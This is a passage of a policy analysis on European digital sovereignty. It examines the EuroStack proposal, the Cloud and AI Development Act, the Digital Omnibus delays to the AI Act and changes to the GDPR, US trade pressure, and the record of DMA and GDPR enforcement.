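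The Cloud and AI Development Act would address two problems that the Commission regards as linked: too little computing capacity in the EU and too much reliance on foreign providers. It would grade cloud services on four levels of assurance and tie public purchasing to a risk assessment. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree to the bill before it becomes law. Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November and supported its aims, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as legislation in progress. It describes support from several European groups and opposition mostly from outside the EU.

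The package adopts Bria's idea of treating several layers together and using public purchasing to change the market. It does not appear to include her proposed digital tax or separation of cloud from AI, and in July 2025 the Commission had already left a digital levy out of its proposals for new EU revenue. Bria does not seem to have commented publicly on the package.

People close to her project have criticised the bill. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the bill's purchasing rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European stack grow. Two of Open Future's directors contributed to the EuroStack report. Irion and Warso object that the bill presents dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem. They also criticise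 a legal test based on contribution to "the preservation of public order", which they think excludes public-sector activities from part of the framework.

The Commission probably had a legal reason for this approach. The EU has promised the United States and other countries access to many public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement, which allows exceptions for security and public order. The plain preference for European companies that Bria proposes would be harder to defend.

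American companies already consider the milder version unfair. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the view of CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. The association has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is compatible with Irion's, since certification could raise costs and divide the market without winning many contracts for European providers.

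### Gaia-X and the Intel plant

Europe has tried some of this before. France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 to reduce dependence on American clouds. Its members wrote common standards so that customers could combine services from different providers, but Gaia-X did not run a cloud itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined as members, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021. Bria and colleagues blame its problems on competing national agendas, red tape, an inability to grow and the lack of a common vision. Francesco Bonfiglio, a former chief executive of Gaia-X, contributed to their report.

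Bria's plan would supply two things that Gaia-X lacked, guaranteed customers and capital. But like Gaia-X, the EuroStack would be a federation in which countries, companies and civil society groups share control, an arrangement that allowed national rivalries to affect Gaia-X. The report proposes an independent governing body modelled on the European Central Bank, but the bank has one main job, to keep prices stable. The EuroStack's governors would have to pursue seven principles, including sustainability, data as a common good and strong democracy, and the report does not make clear which should take priority when they conflict.

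Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg shows that a large subsidy may not get a factory built. Intel planned to spend €30 billion there, and the German government offered almost €10 billion in aid. The project was only delayed when Bria and colleagues wrote about it, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025 because it was short of money and customers. Germany had not paid out the aid, so the main loss was time. Bria can fairly say that a plant owned by an American company would not have given Europe digital sovereignty, and that her plan starts from demand. Meanwhile, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building a subsidised plant in Dresden that is part-owned by European chip companies. It will make less advanced chips, mainly for cars and industry, which European manufacturers buy.

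The report's target for buying European chips also looks unrealistic. It would require half of the processors in critical infrastructure, defence and public administration to be European-made by 2030. Under the 2023 Chips Act, the EU aimed to make 20% of the world's chips by that year, but in 2024 the Commission forecast a share of 11.7%. Chip factories take years to build, and the most advanced one in the EU is Intel's in Ireland. Governments could get closer to the target by buying Intel's Irish chips, but they would still depend on an American company.

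### What it costs to replace imports

A ministry that moves from Microsoft to a European supplier pays to transfer its files, retrain its staff and rewrite programs that relied on Microsoft's tools, and for a while it pays for both systems. If the new service is worse, civil servants lose time every day. These losses add up across an economy, and the money also has other uses. In his 2024 competitiveness report, Mario Draghi judged it too late for Europe to build challengers to the large American cloud companies, because the investment would draw resources from industries where Europe has better prospects. He still wanted a European industry able to supply "sovereign" cloud services where security requires them.

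Bria replies that buying from abroad has a cost too. "The added value doesn't stay in Europe", she told DLD, and she expects European industry to grow poorer as a result. This is the old argument that protecting young industries is worth higher prices now because it brings skills and competition later. Airbus, which the EuroStack report cites as a success, shows that such protection can work. Governments supported Airbus for about three decades before it overtook Boeing. But aircraft designs stay in production for decades, which gave Airbus time to catch up, whereas cloud companies add new services and data centres every year.

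The argument is strongest where a failure would do great harm and the number of users is small. A court or a hospital may reasonably pay extra for a supplier that a foreign government can't switch off, much as it pays for a backup generator, but a furniture shop seems to have little reason to. Bria and colleagues limit their mandatory measures mostly to the public sector and critical infrastructure, which keeps the cost down. But they also want incentives for private companies, and their wider promise of industrial leadership depends on those companies switching suppliers.

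### Build the infrastructure or spread its use

Bratton would rather spread the use of AI than build a stack he considers 15 years late, and there is a good economic case for this. A German machine-tool maker that uses an American model to design better parts earns its profit from the machines, and the fee for the model is a small expense. If it waits for a European model of the same quality, a Korean competitor may take its customers. Most of the gains from electricity also went to the people who used it rather than to the makers of generators.

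In the Noema essay, Bria calls diffusion without sovereignty "the efficient distribution of dependency". Everyone would use AI, but companies in Silicon Valley or Beijing would decide which AI exists and what values it reflects. The more a factory or hospital reorganises its work around a foreign service, the more it loses if the supplier raises prices, changes the product or leaves. Her point is sound, but its importance depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers can keep using it whatever the developer does later, although it will still need foreign chips when the servers wear out.

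Bria's and Bratton's positions are also closer than the essays suggest. The EuroStack report includes a programme to spread AI, with vouchers for small companies, local support centres and free models in European languages. Bria writes that alternatives mean little if European firms keep choosing ChatGPT. She and Bratton disagree mainly about where to spend additional public money, and neither estimates what it would earn in each use.

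Bria rejects the charge that she wants to seal Europe off, saying that "Sovereignty is not autarky". She wants partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on chips, and with India and Brazil on public digital services. The law professor Alberto Alemanno similarly defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and influence their terms in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2026). This answers the charge of self-sufficiency, but Bria's plan is still open to the charge of protectionism, because a Europe-first purchasing rule disadvantages Korean companies as well as American ones. She would have to explain to her partners why they should accept it.

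Bria and colleagues argue that it is not too late for Europe, because AI is changing the cloud market and giving newcomers a second chance. There is some evidence for this in the contract worth more than $17 billion that Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out AI chips, signed with Microsoft in September 2025. New companies can evidently still enter the market, but Europe's share of it has not risen since 2022, and the largest buyers are the companies Bria wants to escape. Bratton and Draghi are probably right that Europe has missed its chance to overtake them. But there is still time for the smaller aim of building a reserve of European computing power for hospitals and public offices.

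## Whether to enforce, loosen or delay the rules

Data centres take years to build, and until Europe has more of them, its laws are its main source of power over the companies that supply its hospitals and public offices. Since November 2025 the EU has been rewriting some of those laws through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission says will make European companies more competitive. Bria has mainly argued instead that Europe does not enforce the laws it has.

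### A later start for the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two bills. One would amend the AI Act, and the other covered the GDPR, cookies, data sharing and cyberattack reporting. The AI bill moved quickly because many duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for those duties were not ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the law. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software, for example, has to work out for itself what counts as good enough data or human oversight. Several governments had also been late in appointing the authorities that would check compliance.

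Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Commission wanted the countdown to the rules to start only once it had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the national governments turned those final deadlines into fixed dates. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

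| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

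The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's power to fine their makers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. So the delay did little for OpenAI or Google as developers of large models. It mostly helped companies that sell AI for specific tasks, many of them European.

For some systems, the delay also lasts beyond the new deadlines. If a system is on the market before its deadline, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting those duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. This gives companies an odd incentive to launch before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The scan software at the hypothetical hospital in Leipzig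 now has until August 2028, and possibly longer if the manufacturer already sells it, although the EU's rules on medical devices apply to it throughout.

The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to make sure their staff understand AI, or register systems that the companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the governments kept both duties in the final law, but weakened the first and shortened the registration form.

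### The GDPR is still under negotiation

The Commission's most disputed proposal for the GDPR concerned the meaning of personal data. If the Leipzig hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the scans to a software company, the scans are still personal data for the hospital, which holds the key to the codes. Under the proposal, they would not have been personal data for a company with no realistic way of identifying the patients, so the GDPR would not have governed what that company did with them. The EU's highest court had already moved partly in this direction. But Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

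National governments rejected the idea early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) records that the first compromise text in the Council also appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the rules on automated decisions and a new definition of scientific research. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, objects that a later draft deleted three of the four main reforms. It also warns that the authorities who turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" may read any new exemptions just as narrowly.

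The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. White reports that they would keep the present definition of personal data, reduce the number of cookie banners and clarify when companies may train AI on personal data. The rules on AI training matter most to technology companies. The GDPR lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Meta already trains its models on Europeans' public posts on this basis, and in May 2025 a German court refused to stop it. The Omnibus would give the practice a clearer legal basis. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaigners call this a blanket permission.

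Parliament had no position of its own by late October, so the final negotiations could not start. Ströbele Romero described its camps as still far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in Parliament's talks to a split inside the EPP, the largest political group.

The Omnibus does not amend the DMA. The Commission had to review that law separately, and in April 2026 it decided not to revise it. Its *DMA Review* explains that many of the obligations have not had time to show their full effect. However, the second Omnibus bill proposed exempting some tailor-made cloud services under older contracts from most of the Data Act's switching rules. This exemption could matter more than cookie banners for Bria's plan, which relies on cities being able to leave their American providers.

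### American threats and the trade deal

Bria made her "not really" remark about enforcement at the Mozilla Festival, eleven days before the Commission published the Omnibus. She gave American pressure as one explanation, meaning threats against regulators and the terms of trade deals. If Europe gives in, she said in SayIt's transcript, "we are not sovereign".

The threats were real, though Bria described them loosely. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He named rules on digital services and digital markets, but not the AI Act, which Bria mentioned. According to press reports, Washington was only considering sanctions on individual officials at that time.

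In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Breton is the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. In her policy brief, Bria treats the bans as a warning to anyone who regulates American platforms. She writes that "Senator" Marco Rubio called Breton a "mastermind", but Rubio was secretary of state by then, and the word came from one of his officials, Sarah Rogers. Officials who enforce competition or privacy law will have noticed the bans, but the bans are weaker evidence of a threat to them because they punished people for work on online speech.

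Bria is less accurate about the trade deal. In a joint statement of August 2025, the United States accepted a 15% ceiling on tariffs for most European goods. The EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and $750 billion of American energy, and that European companies were expected to invest $600 billion in the United States. Bria's policy brief gives the same figures, but they are statements of intent, and the Commission cannot order companies to buy chips.

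At the festival she added that the agreements made Europe sign away its ability to enforce its rules, and that they contained clauses against "woke AI". The joint statement does not sign away that ability or suspend the DMA, the GDPR or the AI Act, and it contains no clause against "woke AI". That phrase comes from an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 about which AI systems American government agencies may buy. The statement does commit both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", which is vague enough to cause arguments later, and it rules out charging platforms for the network traffic they generate.

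The Omnibus does not look like a simple concession to Washington. Mario Draghi called for lighter digital rules in September 2024, before Trump's re-election, and European companies had wanted them for longer. BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) denies that the package is about "yielding to external pressure". The association has its own reasons to say so, but the package's contents support the claim, since it leaves alone the DMA, one of the laws that most annoys the US government. Days after the proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower steel tariffs in Brussels in return for changes to Europe's digital rules, which suggests that the Omnibus had not given him what he wanted.

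Bria's policy brief came out in February 2026, three months after the Omnibus was proposed, but does not discuss it. Her opposition to loosening the rules is therefore an inference from her other statements. That inference is fairly safe for the GDPR, which she praises in the brief for spreading principles of consent and data minimisation around the world. It is less safe for the AI Act's new dates. Bria could accept a delay without contradicting herself, because regulators could not have done much in August 2026 with duties that had no standards and, in some countries, no authority to enforce them.

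### Who gains from simpler rules

The European Commission argues that compliance takes time away from building products. Its *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025) promises that businesses "from factories to start-ups" will spend less time on paperwork, and the Commission expects the simplification to save them up to €5 billion by 2029. Its factsheet *Digital Package* (2025) also presents simpler data rules as a way to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

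The savings from the AI bill are small. Niestadt gives the Commission's estimate as up to €429.5 million a year for the whole EU, about a tenth of the price of one planned AI gigafactory. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the duty on staff knowledge of AI, a duty lawmakers then partly restored. Delaying the rules for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million. Companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, which Europe says it wants more of, would save €2.5 million from easier terms.

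The estimate covers only administrative costs. It leaves out the effects of uncertainty, which can do more damage than paperwork if it makes an investor walk away or a hospital put off buying a product. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there is no official estimate of how the benefits would divide between European and American companies.

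The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, doubts that looser rules would favour European firms. The effect probably differs between the two bills. Documenting a high-risk system costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs Microsoft, so relief from that work should help small companies more, and many of those are European. Wider permission to train AI on personal data would most help Google, Meta and other large platforms, because they hold the most.

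Industry groups wanted more than they got. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies in Brussels, argued that standards were not ready and that a delay alone would do too little. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year between the publication of standards and the start of the duties. The request makes engineering sense, because a company has to redesign and test a product after it learns what the standard requires. The fixed dates do not guarantee that year, and if the standards are late again, companies will have too little time to prepare, as they did in the summer of 2026.

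Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl compared the Commission's text with what Big Tech had lobbied for and saw the companies' influence throughout. Similar wording is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove whose lobbying influenced the Commission, because European companies asked for many of the same things. The final AI law is mixed evidence too. CCIA, the Big Tech association, wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and got them. It also wanted existing systems to have twelve months to start marking AI-generated content, but the Commission had offered six and the final law allows four.

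Niestadt records that the European Digital SME Alliance, whose secretary general is the EuroStack contributor Sebastiano Toffaletti, called the AI bill "a step forward" but warned that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence. The Alliance also asked for a European preference in public purchasing. So one can support both the Omnibus and most of Bria's industrial policy.

### Supporters of sovereignty disagree about enforcement

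People who want European alternatives to American technology also disagree about how much enforcement matters. The industry group around Cristina Caffarra asks governments to buy, sell and fund European products. On that view, long cases against Google are a distraction, because the fines go into a public budget and years of appeals leave Europe with no more servers than before. The verdict in CEPA's article that "None of it has worked" reflects the same thinking.

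The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group whose European work Max von Thun directs, argues that strict enforcement of the DMA would itself reduce dependence by creating openings for European companies. A small search engine with a good product may still fail if every phone comes with Google installed. Subsidies will not help it much, because it lacks access to users.

Bria partly agrees with both sides. Her view that rules should make room for alternatives is close to von Thun's argument. But at the festival she also wanted "less talk about regulation per se" and more building, which is close to Caffarra's view. Her position is consistent if enforcement opens a market and public money helps someone enter it, so it matters whether enforcement has opened any markets.

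### What the fines have changed

The Commission imposed its first DMA fines in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept combined use of their data or pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reports that Google became the third company fined on 23 July 2026, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its app store. Google's fine was €890 million, which brought the total to about €1.6 billion in the first two and a half years of the DMA's obligations.

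When Bria said "not really", the Commission had already fined two of the world's largest companies. But she had a point about speed. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to decide such cases within twelve months. It opened all three in March 2024, and took thirteen months to reach the Apple and Meta decisions and twenty-eight to reach the Google decisions. In spring 2026 the Open Markets Institute cited reports that fear of American retaliation was holding up decisions. Members of the European Parliament were demanding stronger enforcement at the time, according to Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026). American pressure may well have slowed decisions, but the Commission still fined Google with new American tariffs in prospect, according to the headline of Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

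The fine of about $1 billion probably did Alphabet little harm, since the company had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and the fine amounts to roughly one day's sales. The law would have allowed a fine about forty times as large. The order to change the services matters more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further payments of up to 5% of its global revenue, according to Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*. Google replied that its earlier attempts to comply had reduced bookings for the travel industry, because users no longer saw direct links to hotels and airlines. It also said that looser control of its app store would expose users to unsafe apps. Google has an interest in making both objections, but they deserve consideration, partly because some of the hotels that lost bookings were European.

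The DMA has changed some markets. The Commission's review reports that phones now offer users a choice of browser and search engine, and that Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo have gained users as a result. Rival app stores have opened on the iPhone, and about 40 outside developers have connected to the platforms' tools for moving personal data. At least one new messaging service can exchange messages with WhatsApp. The Commission is assessing its own law, and it gives no market shares, so these gains could be very small.

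The gains from the DMA also do not all go to European companies. DuckDuckGo is American, and so is Epic Games, which runs one of the new app stores. Ecosia is German and Qwant is French, but for years both bought most of their search results from Microsoft, so users who left Google for Ecosia often switched from one American supplier to another without knowing it. The two companies have since begun to build a European search index together. Their case shows how regulation and investment fit together in Bria's argument, since the DMA brought Ecosia more users, but only investment can give it an index of its own.

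Fines under the GDPR have been larger but have done less to reduce dependence. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it, and ordered the company to stop. Before the deadline, the Commission and the US government agreed a new legal basis for such transfers. Meta appealed against the fine and the transfers continued. In 2025 the same regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China. Fines have continued since, and the news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* lists a record penalty for a Microsoft subsidiary over data from the dating app Grindr.

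The Meta case supports Bria more than any of the DMA decisions do. The regulator used its powers in full, but Europe could not do without the service for long enough to enforce the order. Its governments eventually changed the legal basis but left Europe just as dependent on the service. Stricter enforcement would have forced European politicians to choose between obeying the law and keeping Facebook running, and none of them was eager to make that choice.

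The DMA has no enforcement record in cloud computing. The Commission opened its investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services only in November 2025, one day before it published the Omnibus. Von Thun's argument that enforcement helps European firms grow has therefore not been tested in the market where Bria most wants them to grow.
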